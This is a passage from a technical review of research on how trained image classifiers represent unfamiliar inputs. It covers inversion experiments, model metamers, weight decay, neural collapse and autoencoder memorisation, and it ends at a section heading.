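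*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructed images from the class scores, one layer deeper, using a second network trained for the task instead of the pixel search. Both the classifier and the reconstruction network were trained only on ImageNet. The test images came from CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). Scores from a robust ResNet-152 gave substantially better reconstructions than scores from an ordinary one.

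A reconstruction network trained only to produce ImageNet pictures should, if anything, be biased towards producing them. So when it reproduces an unfamiliar image well, the scores must have contained information specific to that image. A poor reconstruction is ambiguous, because the scores may lack the information or the network may not have learned to use it. The two studies show that training a classifier on photographs doesn't inevitably remove what is unfamiliar about an input, even from the classifier's last layers, but neither shows that ordinary networks avoid the pull Badger describes.

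Four years after the report's first version, nobody seems to have published a replication of the noise experiment or a direct test of the claim. Later papers cite the report for other reasons. Badger (2024) uses its inversion method in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval* to study how much of a text survives in a language model. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) cites its measurements of invertibility on image datasets to support the point that different inputs in a finite dataset almost always produce different outputs. That point has no bearing on how close an unfamiliar input's output is to the outputs of familiar inputs.

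### Vision transformers and mixers

Badger returned to the question of other architectures in a web page called *Representation in Vision Transformers and Attentionless Models*. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of identical blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a small fully connected network that processes each patch separately. An MLP-mixer has the same overall design but uses another fully connected network in place of attention.

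Badger first tested ViT-B/32, a transformer with 12 blocks and patches of 32 × 32 pixels. In the untrained model, the recovered dalmatian was about as clear after the last block as after the first, whereas the untrained ResNet-50 had lost more with each stage. However, the dalmatian was already unclear after the first block. The input stage reduces the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 image to 37,632, so much of the detail can be lost before the first block. Badger also reports that it was hard to get these searches to pass the success check.

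To examine the blocks after the input stage, Badger attached untrained blocks to a trained input stage. With 1,500 search steps, the recovered image of the Tesla coil got worse with depth. With 105,000 steps, the image from the last block was better than the 1,500-step image from the first block. Badger concludes that most of the loss in image quality came from poor conditioning.

These results weaken one part of the case for a general pull. In the explanation for ResNets, the architecture loses the dalmatian's spots and training replaces what was lost. If a transformer's blocks keep most of what they receive, training has less to replace. But the blocks in both experiments had random weights, so the results can't show what training puts into deep layers.

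Badger reports much less about fully trained models. Badger removed either all the attention steps or all the per-patch networks from a trained ViT-L/16, a larger transformer with 24 blocks. Without attention, the deeper layers slightly highlighted certain areas of the Tesla coil. Without the per-patch networks, they did not. The results for the dalmatian were the same. For mixers trained on ImageNet, the recovered images were broadly similar to those from the smaller transformers, though perhaps slightly clearer in the deeper layers. Badger describes nothing like the dalmatian's new spots in either architecture, and doesn't report repeating the noise experiment on them.

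These models are also hard to compare with ResNet-50 because they classify images differently. ResNet-50 uses all of its Conv5 output, while ViT-B/32 uses a single extra vector, the *class token*, which passes through the blocks with the 49 patch vectors. Badger inverted all 50 vectors together, so the patch vectors could preserve a good copy of the coil even if training had pulled the class token onto the training representations.

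*Transformer and Mixer Features*, another of Badger's pages, suggests that the result depends on which vectors are inverted. Badger inverted only the first 28 patch vectors, roughly the top two rows of the image, and recovered the picture with some accuracy from a mixer but not from a vision transformer. A test of the claim in a transformer would therefore have to examine the class token separately and compare it with the class tokens of the training images.

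## Could the recovered images mislead about what the layer does?

Badger's search returns one preimage, but many other images would match the same representation about as well. The result depends on the start image, any smoothing during the search, and the kinds of pattern the network responds to most strongly. Any of these could make the recovered image look like the training data even if the target's representation is far from the training representations.

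Badger partly concedes this when explaining why synthesising images from class scores requires smoothing and similar aids. Many images produce the same scores, so there is "no guarantee that these images resemble natural ones" from the class.

### Leftover static

The search starts from light grey static and doesn't change any pattern in it that the layer ignores. Some of the noise in the Tesla coil picture recovered from the noise-trained network may therefore be left over from the static Badger started with.

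The arithmetic mostly supports Badger. The start noise has a standard deviation of 1/20 and the training noise 1/3, so static left over from the start image could supply only about 2% of the variance in a picture that matched the training noise. The smoothed searches also give reason to doubt that the start image explains much. At its initial width, one pass of the blur averages nine neighbouring pixels almost equally, which cuts independent noise to about a third of its strength, and the search blurs the picture again at every step. Repeated blurring would remove the static from the start image, yet the smoothed and unsmoothed pictures looked much the same.

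Badger doesn't report how strong the recovered noise was, though. The correlation between the recovered image and the start image would help to estimate it. The correlation would be close to 1 if the search had left the static unchanged, and about 0.15 if it had added enough independent noise to match the strength of the training images.

Smoothing causes a different problem with photographs. Photographs are mostly smooth, so a search that prefers smooth images will return something more like a photograph whatever the layer does. Engstrom and colleagues warn that adding preferences like this makes it hard to separate their effect from the model's. Badger answers that the dalmatian's new spots also appeared without the blur.

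### Sensitivity to fine patterns

If the search itself produced most of the noise, the network need not have stored any. At each step, the search adds the pattern that improves the match fastest, so if the network is especially sensitive to fine patterns, the search will tend to add fine patterns whatever the target is.

Training on noise could well make a network sensitive in this way. In independent noise, three quarters of the variance is in patterns that repeat within four pixels in at least one direction, whereas most of the variance in photographs is in broad areas of light and dark. A network that has to tell 10,000 noise images apart will probably rely on the fine patterns, because most of the differences between the images are there.

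A single unit can show the effect. It takes an image described by two numbers, the strength *c* of a coarse shape and the strength *f* of a fine texture, and computes 0.1*c* + 2*f*. The target is pure shape, with *c* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the unit outputs 0.1. A search that starts from a blank image follows the gradient, which contains 20 times as much texture as shape, and stops at about *c* = 0.0025 and *f* = 0.05. The output is again 0.1, a perfect match, but the recovered image has almost none of the shape and has a texture that the target lacked. This happens even though the unit stores no training images and the target's representation has not moved.

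Badger could reply that the sensitivity itself came from the training data, so the layer does in a sense impose what it learned. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than the original because it is about which image a search will find rather than where the layer sends the coil.

If the picture recovered for the coil had a correlation of 0.05 with one particular training image, the network would almost certainly have stored something about that image. Such a match would be hard to explain by sensitivity alone, because two independent noise images of this size have a correlation of about 0.002, positive or negative, and even the best match among 10,000 would normally stay below 0.01. Finding no such match would prove little, since very different images can share a representation.

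### The geometry of noise images

The training images are noise images that lie about 173 units from plain mid-grey and 244 from one another. The squared distance from mid-grey is on average the number of pixel values times the variance of each, or 268,203 × 1/9 ≈ 29,800. Because so many pixel values vary independently, the images are far from forming a low-dimensional manifold. The independence also keeps their distance from mid-grey nearly constant, with a standard deviation of only about a quarter of a unit, so they lie in a very thin shell.

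The difference between two noise images has twice the variance at every pixel, so the gap is √2 times the radius, and it hardly varies either. For a fresh noise image, the nearest of the 10,000 training images would be about 243 units away. (If Badger clipped the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, the radius would be about 152 and the gap about 215.)

A thin shell is a curved surface, so it is a manifold in the mathematical sense, but it has 268,202 dimensions, one fewer than the space around it.

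The best reply is that the relevant manifold is in the layer, not the pixels. The network learned to sort 10,000 noise images under 100 labels, so its deep layers may have packed them into 100 tight clusters. The coil could have landed in one of these, which would mean the network had mapped it onto the training representations. But a network that memorised particular images won't necessarily send a new noise image to any of the clusters. The recovered picture is presumably new, so its grain isn't evidence that either it or the coil belongs to a cluster.

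### Restarting the search from different images

Inverting the same layer for the same target from many different start images would help to separate details that the layer discarded from details that it imposed. If the dalmatian's spots fall in different places each time, the layer discarded their positions and the search filled them in. If the same wrong spots appear every time, the network imposed them.

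The five reconstructions by Mahendran and Vedaldi were an early version of this idea. Their follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), says that different random starts should give different reconstructions, and that the differences give insight into the representation's invariances. Badger doesn't report comparing the spots across random starts.

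A proper test would start the searches from black images, white images, coarse blotches and unrelated photographs. Fresh grey static for each run would not be enough, because two such images are only about 37 units apart, compared with 518 for a black image and a white one. The same wrong spots might come back because every search began from nearly the same grey picture. The toy unit above would return the same texture from any nearly blank start, although it has stored nothing.

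The test should also include the dalmatian with its spots painted in other places, because the original photograph is always one of the preimages. However badly a layer distorts the dalmatian, the photograph still produces exactly the search's target representation. If the same wrong spots kept appearing, that would mean that the layer gives two spot patterns nearly the same representation and that the search reaches the wrong pattern more easily. To show that the training data made it easier, one could repeat the test on a second network trained on the same photographs from different random weights. Spots that came from the training photographs should appear there as well.

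Engstrom and colleagues came close to running this test on the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, using unrelated photographs as start images. Ordinary networks tended to return something like the start image, as one would expect if the layer had discarded the details or represented them only weakly. Robust networks produced an image resembling the target from every start image the researchers tried, although many of these networks had learned only nine broad groups of animals.

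Badger could fairly object that the penultimate layer averages over positions, so it must lose some detail about where things are. But the new spots appeared at Conv4, which still keeps a grid of positions.

### Matching images that people cannot recognise

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a similar search on a far larger scale in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network.

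They started from noise almost like Badger's, with a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, and ran 24,000 steps per image. Their success check was also stricter. On each of three measures, the match had to be better than the matches in a million random pairs of training images, and the network had to give the metamer the same class as the photograph.

People viewed metamers of 400 photographs, made for ten image classifiers including ResNet-50. They saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their accuracy fell with each later stage and was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks classified the metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Many of the late-stage metamers look like noise. Changing the optimisation method affected their appearance somewhat, but people still couldn't recognise them.

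Inverting a deep layer often produces a noise-like image, even when the network was trained on photographs, as Feather and colleagues' classifiers were. It would be absurd to conclude that those classifiers map photographs onto noise. Recovering noise from a noise-trained network is therefore much weaker evidence of such a mapping than it first appears.

Comparing layers at different depths gives Badger a partial answer. People did worst on metamers from the last stages, whereas the noise-trained network already gave noise-like pictures in its middle layers. The same search on the ImageNet-trained network gave clearer pictures there, so training on noise did change something in those layers, though not necessarily where they send the coil.

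Metamers also do not show that Badger's claim is false. Even if a layer mapped every unfamiliar input exactly onto a training representation, static could be one of the inputs that produce that representation, and the search could find the static first.

Feather and colleagues also found that adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothing penalties made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, easier to recognise, though adversarial training helped more. The penalties also tended to make the activations match less well. With the strongest smoothness penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first ReLU stage passed the check. A preference for smoothness can therefore spoil the match even in a network trained on photographs, which offers another explanation for why Badger's smoothed search failed on the noise-trained network.

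Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. The others generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the ordinary ResNet-50, even though many of them had trained on the same photographs. If the search had been recovering content imposed by the shared training data, the other networks should have recognised more of them. Feather and colleagues concluded that some of the differences each network ignores are particular to that network. They also caution that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly.

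Two later studies show that whether the recovered images are recognisable depends heavily on the search method. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. But when the search had to match several convolutional networks at once, switching between them every few steps, it could produce natural-looking metamers that people recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a search without gradients to find images that produce similar responses in a network. For the late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than gradient-based metamers, even though the new images were further from the original photographs. So these late layers respond in much the same way to natural-looking images and to static.

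### What untrained networks say about the missing spots

According to Badger, the architecture loses the dalmatian's original spots and training supplies new ones. The first claim is in doubt because He and colleagues recovered detailed pictures from every convolutional layer of an untrained VGG-19.

Kun He and colleagues used no smoothing or other penalty, so the detail in the recovered images can't have come from a built-in preference for natural images. For a late convolutional layer, 100 steps on the untrained network gave a better picture than 2,000 steps on the trained one, and doubling the limit to 4,000 did not improve the trained result. So in VGG-19, training seems to make the detail hard to recover. The researchers suspect that successful inversions depend more on a network's structure than on what it has learned.

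*Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* found the same ordering with a different method. Its explanation is that training may discard information irrelevant to the classes and store the rest in a form that suits classification but is harder to turn back into an image. Filtering predicts the loss of irrelevant information, and neither effect requires a pull towards the training data.

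Badger's comparison still holds for ResNet-50, where the trained and untrained networks went through the same search. The VGG-19 results don't rule out mapping onto the training representations, since that would also destroy detail. But they suggest that the account of the spots may not apply to convolutional networks in general.

### Training a second network to do the inversion

A learned decoder needs no start image. Dosovitskiy and Brox, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2016), trained one decoder for each layer of AlexNet to rebuild photographs from that layer's output. Each decoder was trained to minimise the squared pixel error, which is lowest when it returns the average of all the natural images that could have produced that output. If the output doesn't contain the positions of a dog's spots, the average has a grey smear instead of spots.

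A decoder is therefore a useful addition to the restart test. Its picture is blurred where the layer doesn't determine the image, whereas a gradient search produces equally distinct spots whether or not the layer fixed their positions. Running a decoder on Conv4 of Badger's network would show whether the dalmatian comes back with a smeared coat, the right spots, or distinct spots in the wrong places.

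Conv4 could contain the true positions of the spots even though Badger's search returned others. Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and rough positions of objects even from AlexNet's class scores. When they applied Mahendran and Vedaldi's gradient search to the same network, it produced sharper pictures from the higher layers but completely lost colour and position. The layers still contained that information, but the gradient search had failed to recover it.

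Decoders can also add content of their own. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted several older, hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures. The decoder often coloured grass, trees, sea and sky correctly, and occasionally chose a wrong colour elsewhere. The descriptors contain no colour and were not learned from data, so the colour must have come from the photographs used to train the decoder. Inverters based on diffusion models, which generate much more realistic pictures, make this problem worse.

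*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, by Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, used a decoder that can produce several images from the same class scores. It takes the 1,000 scores and 120 random numbers and generates a 64 × 64 image. During training, another network checked whether the image looked real and matched the scores. Changing the random numbers while keeping the scores fixed amounts to a restart test.

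Teterwak and colleagues found that the reconstructions generally kept the original colour, texture and background. The random numbers mostly made small changes to shape, pose, size and position, and they often flipped the picture from left to right but not upside down. The images varied more for an ordinary ResNet-152 than for a robust one. Four people who compared reconstructions with the originals preferred the robust network's version in 76.5% of cases. The decoder doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so an easier search can't explain this advantage, which suggests that robust scores contain more information about the picture.

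Their pictures look realistic but often fail to preserve even the predicted class, so they are not reliable preimages. When the ordinary classifier had classified the original correctly, it gave the reconstruction the same class only 49% of the time, compared with 54% for the robust classifier.

Their reconstructions of unfamiliar digits and clothing are evidence against an unavoidable pull, at least in robust classifiers, but another of their results seems more favourable to Badger. When they rotated photographs by 90 degrees, the robust classifier's reconstructions badly distorted the animals but reproduced textures fairly well. Animals are nearly always upright in ImageNet, so the classifier may have forced the sideways animals into familiar arrangements.

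The decoder could equally be the cause, as Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge, because it had also trained on upright pictures. Training a new decoder on rotated photographs, while leaving the classifier unchanged, would help test this. If the new decoder recovered the animals, the scores must have contained the information.

### Which details classifiers lose

Comparing representations directly avoids the problems of choosing a preimage. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, examined which pictures lie close together at different depths. They compared two classifiers, the transformer ViT and the convolutional network ConvNeXt, with DINOv2, which learned from images without class labels, and iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel.

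They measured three low-level properties of 2,000 photographs: edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness. For each property, they took the 100 photographs that scored highest, the 100 in the middle and the 100 that scored lowest, which gave nine groups. They then counted how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it. About 15% would by chance, but more than 48% did in the early layers of all four models.

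In the late layers, the share fell significantly for both classifiers but stayed high for DINOv2 and iGPT. Over the same layers, the classifiers' neighbours became more alike in meaning, which Mahaut and Baroni checked using names people had given to the pictured objects. Their explanation is that a classifier no longer needs low-level information once it has identified what the picture shows. Filtering predicts this pattern, which depends on the training objective, since DINOv2 kept both kinds of information.

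Mahaut and Baroni say the classifiers discard low-level information, which may be too strong a claim. Their measure shows that colour and texture no longer determine which pictures are close together. A decoder might still recover them, as Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colour from AlexNet's class scores.

Badger's account is also consistent with the result. If a layer moved a picture onto another picture's representation, the first picture would lose its own colours and edges, so its neighbours would share those colours and edges less often. The main experiments also used only natural photographs, and they took into account only the neighbours' rank, not their distance. A picture of static would have ten nearest neighbours whether it was close to the photographs or far from all of them.

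## What does training do to the parts of an input that the training data never varied?

Recovered images and neighbour rankings don't show how far an unfamiliar input's representation is from the training representations, but the mathematics of training gives some reasons to expect one answer over another. In the plane used earlier, training cats are at (1, 0), training dogs are at (−1, 0) and an unfamiliar picture is at (0.2, 3). The weights that multiply the vertical coordinate determine what happens to the 3, and training sets those weights using pictures in which that coordinate is always zero.

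### Directions that get no gradient

A network's first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Training repeatedly adjusts *W* to lower the loss *L*, which measures how badly the network's scores fit the labels. For each training picture *x*ᵢ there is an error vector δᵢ, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each of the layer's weighted sums changed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

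∂L/∂W = Σᵢ δᵢ xᵢᵀ.

If a direction *v* is at right angles to every training picture, then xᵢᵀv = 0 for all of them, and multiplying the gradient by *v* gives Σᵢ δᵢ(xᵢᵀv) = 0. No gradient step changes *Wv*, so the trained layer responds to *v* exactly as it did with its random starting weights.

Suppose a unit in the plane starts with a horizontal weight of 0.1 and a vertical weight of 0.4. Training might raise the horizontal weight to 5, but the vertical weight stays at 0.4. The unfamiliar picture has a vertical coordinate of 3, which adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the unit's sum both before and after training. So training has not removed the strange part of the picture or pulled it towards the cats.

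This holds for gradient descent with or without momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), because every step is a sum of such gradients. The Adam optimiser scales each weight's step separately, so the result can fail for directions that combine several pixels, but it still holds for a pixel that is always zero.

If a coordinate never varies but isn't zero, training instead uses its weight as a second bias. For example, if the vertical coordinate were 2 in every training picture, the gradient for its weight would be twice the gradient for the unit's bias. A new picture with a different vertical coordinate would then shift the unit's sum by an amount that training never tested.

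Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out the effect of the leftover weights in two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace. They trained only the first layer. Suppose an input has *d* values, ℓ independent directions are perpendicular to the subspace, and *k* of the *m* hidden units are active. With high probability, the output's gradient along those ℓ directions has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). If half the units are active and ℓ is 90% of *d*, this lower bound is about 0.47.

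They also proved that, when ℓ is large enough compared with the number of hidden units, a small step along a single off-data direction can typically flip the label of a point in the subspace. Such a step takes the input further from the training data of both classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves that similar networks are almost linear along off-data directions over moderate distances. These networks do not pull off-data inputs back towards the training data.

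Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) objected in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that this vulnerability comes from stopping training early and starting with large weights. With the usual losses, the weights along the data directions keep growing if training continues, so the weights that training leaves fixed become negligible by comparison. In their model, the clusters of training data also have small random offsets outside the main subspace, and the network learns to use these as extra biases. Changes along those directions can therefore flip the label even after training has converged.

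### How quickly weight decay removes the leftover

Most image classifiers are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that get no gradient. With a learning rate (step size) of η and a decay setting of λ, each step multiplies a weight that gets no gradient by 1 − ηλ. After *T* steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of that weight is left. Melamed and colleagues showed that the bound on the off-data gradient shrinks by the same factor.

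At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step removes 0.005% of the weight on the vertical coordinate. After 100,000 steps, about 0.7% of that weight remains, and the unfamiliar picture's vertical coordinate adds 0.008 to the unit's sum instead of 1.2. Weight decay therefore removes nearly all of the vertical coordinate's effect, which ordinary gradients did not do. It doesn't change the picture's horizontal coordinate of 0.2, so it gives no reason for the picture to move to (1, 0).

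The speed of the decay depends heavily on the training settings. Momentum of 0.9 makes it about ten times faster, so 10,000 steps have the same effect as 100,000 without momentum. With a learning rate of only 0.001 and no momentum, 95% of the leftover weight remains after 100,000 steps.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) shows how much weight decay can matter in small transformers that classify sequences of symbols. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay followed the same rule on unfamiliar sequences. Without it, 18 of 30 followed a different rule, which was only about 55% accurate on those sequences but did not reduce accuracy on familiar ones.

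### Why convolution weakens the result

ResNet-50's first layer applies the same filters to every 7 × 7 patch it processes, each of which contains 147 numbers. A filter's gradient is a sum over the patches in all the training pictures, so training leaves a direction unchanged only if it is at right angles to every patch. A single 299 × 299 picture supplies 22,500 patches. Across a collection of photographs, the patches vary in practically all 147 directions, though only slightly in some.

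The exact result therefore applies to almost nothing in the first layer of a convolutional network. A weaker version still holds, because fine patterns vary little in photographs and so contribute little to the gradient. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the small changes that flip a network's answer generally don't lie along the directions in which the training data vary most.

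Even the weaker version doesn't apply to the first layer of Badger's noise-trained network, because independent noise varies equally in all of that layer's 147 input directions. But in a fully connected network trained on the same 10,000 noise images, at least 258,203 of the 268,203 input directions would get no gradient, because the images can span at most 10,000.

The formula also applies to deeper layers, with the previous layer's representations in place of the pictures. These representations may vary in far fewer directions than the pictures do. But they change during training, so a direction that gets no gradient at one step may get some at another. Melamed and colleagues leave convolutional networks and curved data manifolds as open problems.

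### Neural collapse

In the last layers, long training tends to produce a much more rigid arrangement called neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, set out its four properties:

1. The penultimate representations of all training pictures in a class converge on the class mean.
2. The class means spread out evenly. Measured from their overall average, they have equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1) for *C* classes. Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120° apart, and 1,000 are just over 90° apart.
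3. The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean, again measured from the overall average.
4. The network chooses the class with the nearest mean.

The cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (−1, 0) are a fully collapsed pair. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (2026) describes weight decay as necessary for reaching this arrangement with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss.

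Collapse constrains only the training representations and the last layer's weights, so it doesn't imply that every input ends up at a class mean. Three networks could give the cats and dogs these same collapsed representations but place the unfamiliar picture differently. One might pass on both coordinates and leave it at (0.2, 3), another might drop the vertical coordinate and put it at (0.2, 0), and a third might keep only the sign of the horizontal coordinate and put it at (1, 0). Their training losses would be identical. The fourth property does extend to new inputs, so all three networks would classify the picture as a cat, but it doesn't determine how close to the cats the picture has to be.

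Even for new pictures of familiar classes, the features may not collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, note that collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, say that perfect collapse is rare in practice and assume instead that each class's features stay within some distance of their mean.

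Liu and Qin hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs should lie nearer the origin than familiar ones, because training pushes only the familiar classes apart. They tested this hypothesis on trained models.

### A proof that unfamiliar classes go to the origin

In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay* (December 2025), Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann studied networks that learn several tasks in sequence. They treated a class from an earlier task as unfamiliar once it no longer appeared in training, and proved that its average representation goes to zero under neural collapse and weight decay.

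They define a class as unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if its mean representation is at right angles to *S*, the space spanned by the training class means after subtracting their overall average. In the plane, *S* is the horizontal axis, so a class whose pictures average (0, 3) qualifies. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, both past and future classes came close to meeting this definition.

The argument has three steps.

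1. Once the third property of collapse holds, the last layer's weights all lie in *S*. Moving a representation at right angles to *S* then leaves the differences between the class scores unchanged.
2. The loss therefore provides no gradient in those directions.
3. Weight decay shrinks whatever is there by a factor of 1 − ηλ at each step.

If the alignment sets in at step t₀, the class mean at step *t* is

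μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) μ(t₀).

A class that averaged (0, 3) would move towards (0, 0). The proof assumes exact alignment from t₀ onwards, a small learning rate and some weight decay.

However, the result is about the class average, and the individual pictures need not go to zero. Suppose half the pictures of an unfamiliar class land at (1, 0) and the other half at (−1, 0). Their average is the origin, as the proposition requires, although each picture coincides with a training representation. Badger's mapping and the origin proposition could therefore both be true in this example. (They would be harder to reconcile in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, where no value is ever negative. Values there can't cancel, so an average near zero requires nearly every picture to be near zero.)

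The second step also needs more than the alignment of the last layer. The weights in earlier layers affect many parts of a representation at once, so an update that moves training pictures within *S* could also move an unfamiliar picture outside it, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

The decay may also be too slow to matter. For ResNets on CIFAR-100, Lanzillotta and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training on the first task took 200 passes through about 5,000 pictures in batches of 64, or roughly 15,700 steps. At the proposition's rate, about 85% of the off-*S* component would remain even if the alignment were exact from the first step. Substantial shrinkage in such a network would need another cause, such as the poor match between unfamiliar inputs and later weights that Kang and colleagues describe.

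### Training as filtering

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes that training makes each layer amplify the directions of its input that most affect the network's output.

The matrix WᵀW records how much a layer stretches each direction. To measure how much each direction matters, take the gradient gᵢ of the network's output with respect to the layer's input for training picture *i*, form the matrix gᵢgᵢᵀ, and average over the *n* training pictures. This is the *average gradient outer product*, and the proposed rule is

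WᵀW ∝ (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

In the plane, if the output depends only on the horizontal coordinate, every gradient has the form (*g*, 0). The average matrix then has a nonzero entry only for the horizontal direction, so the layer stretches inputs horizontally and its output doesn't depend on their height.

The two sides of the formula agree well in practice. In networks with five hidden layers trained on 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. For four tasks on photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports high correlations for a version based on image patches in AlexNet, VGG and ResNets trained on ImageNet, the kinds of network that Badger and others inverted. But the formula has been proved only in special cases, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) notes that the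 match is typically imperfect and depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training method.

A network may rely on different directions from the ones a person would choose. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and the rule indicated that it relied on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27. This network could therefore classify an unfamiliar picture as showing lipstick if the eyes resembled those of lipstick wearers in the training data, without the picture's representation moving onto that of any training face.

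This rule describes what training adds, because the researchers subtracted the starting weights first in the tabular comparison. It is therefore consistent with the finding that off-data weights never change. Amplifying the useful directions can also filter an input without removing anything. Suppose a layer stretches the horizontal direction tenfold and leaves the vertical one alone. The cats move to (10, 0) and the unfamiliar picture to (2, 3), which is about 8.5 from the cats. Dividing by ten to correct for the stretching gives 0.85, compared with 3.1 before. Removing the vertical direction completely would give 0.8.

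Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, connected this filtering to neural collapse. They built networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix based on the average gradient outer product and applying a random, untrained layer. After 18 layers, the training images had almost fully collapsed onto their class means. The multiplication caused all of the tightening within classes, and the random layers partly undid it. In ordinary networks that started from small weights, multiplication by the weights also accounted for most of the collapse.

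So the training cats can end up together simply because the layers discard what distinguishes one cat from another. An unfamiliar picture passed through the same layers also loses its height, but it keeps its own horizontal coordinate. This prediction is less reliable for very strange inputs, because the rule averages gradients over training pictures, and a strange input may activate different ReLU units, for which those gradients are a poor guide.

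### Networks that return their training examples

Training can produce a pull very similar to the one Badger describes, but in a different kind of network. An *autoencoder* is trained to reproduce its input image. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained a 14-layer autoencoder on 20 handwritten digits and a convolutional one on ten small photographs. Both networks had far more capacity than they needed. Given an arbitrary new image, each returned one of its training images in a single pass.

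Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, did this on a larger scale with repeated passes. They trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 ImageNet photographs until the loss was below 10⁻⁸, then fed each output back in as the next input. They started from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of noise, and every end point they found was a training photograph. Some of their other autoencoders had additional end points, and a single pass sometimes returned something close to the input.

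The 500 photographs are *attractors*, meaning that the network returns each one unchanged and repeated passes bring nearby images closer to it. If each pass halves the distance, an image that starts 8 units away is 1 unit away after three passes.

The reconstruction objective rewards storing the training images, because the loss reaches zero only if the network can output every one of them exactly. It doesn't require attraction, since a network that copied any input would also have zero loss. The attraction comes from the solutions that gradient descent tends to find. A single linear layer *A* shows how this starts. Each training step adds a multiple of

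Σᵢ (xᵢ − Axᵢ) xᵢᵀ

to the weights. If the weights start at zero, every output is a combination of training images, whatever the input. Deep autoencoders go further and contract towards individual images.

A classifier is trained to predict labels. The corresponding formula for its last layer uses errors in the class scores instead of the autoencoder's errors in the image, so the targets it stores are labels. The loss is low once the correct class scores well above the others. A picture at (0.2, 0) gets the label "cat" without moving to (1, 0), and the loss doesn't require any hidden layer to reproduce a training representation from an unfamiliar input. A classifier also processes each picture only once, and nothing in its objective makes the training representations fixed points of its layers.

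Attraction could still arise in a classifier as a by-product, especially if the classifier has memorised its training data, as Badger's noise-trained network did. But even in autoencoders, attraction depends on the architecture. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved that a one-layer linear convolutional autoencoder trained on a single image preserves every direction of its input, so it can't map every input to that image. Deeper convolutional autoencoders did memorise their images.

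### Where each account puts the unfamiliar picture

| Account | Where (0.2, 3) should land | Distance to nearest training representation |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient off the data and no weight decay | (0.2, 3) | 3.1 |
| Strong weight decay, or amplification of useful directions | about (0.2, 0), after correcting for scale | about 0.8 |
| Neural collapse alone | anywhere | no prediction |
| Origin proposition | class average near (0, 0), individual pictures may differ | about 1 for the average |
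| Attraction to stored examples | (1, 0) | 0 |

The accounts also differ on how changing the training would affect unfamiliar inputs. If leftover weights keep these inputs far from the training representations, stronger weight decay should bring them closer. If a classifier behaves like the autoencoders, unfamiliar inputs should move onto particular training representations as the classifier memorises its data.

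## Where do unfamiliar inputs land when their deep representations are measured?

In most measurements, the representations of unfamiliar inputs don't land on those of the training data, but where they land varies. In some studies they shrink, in others they are of ordinary size but point in unusual directions, and in one language model a layer makes them much larger. The evidence for shrinkage is the most detailed and comes mainly from Kang and colleagues.

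### A pull toward a default answer

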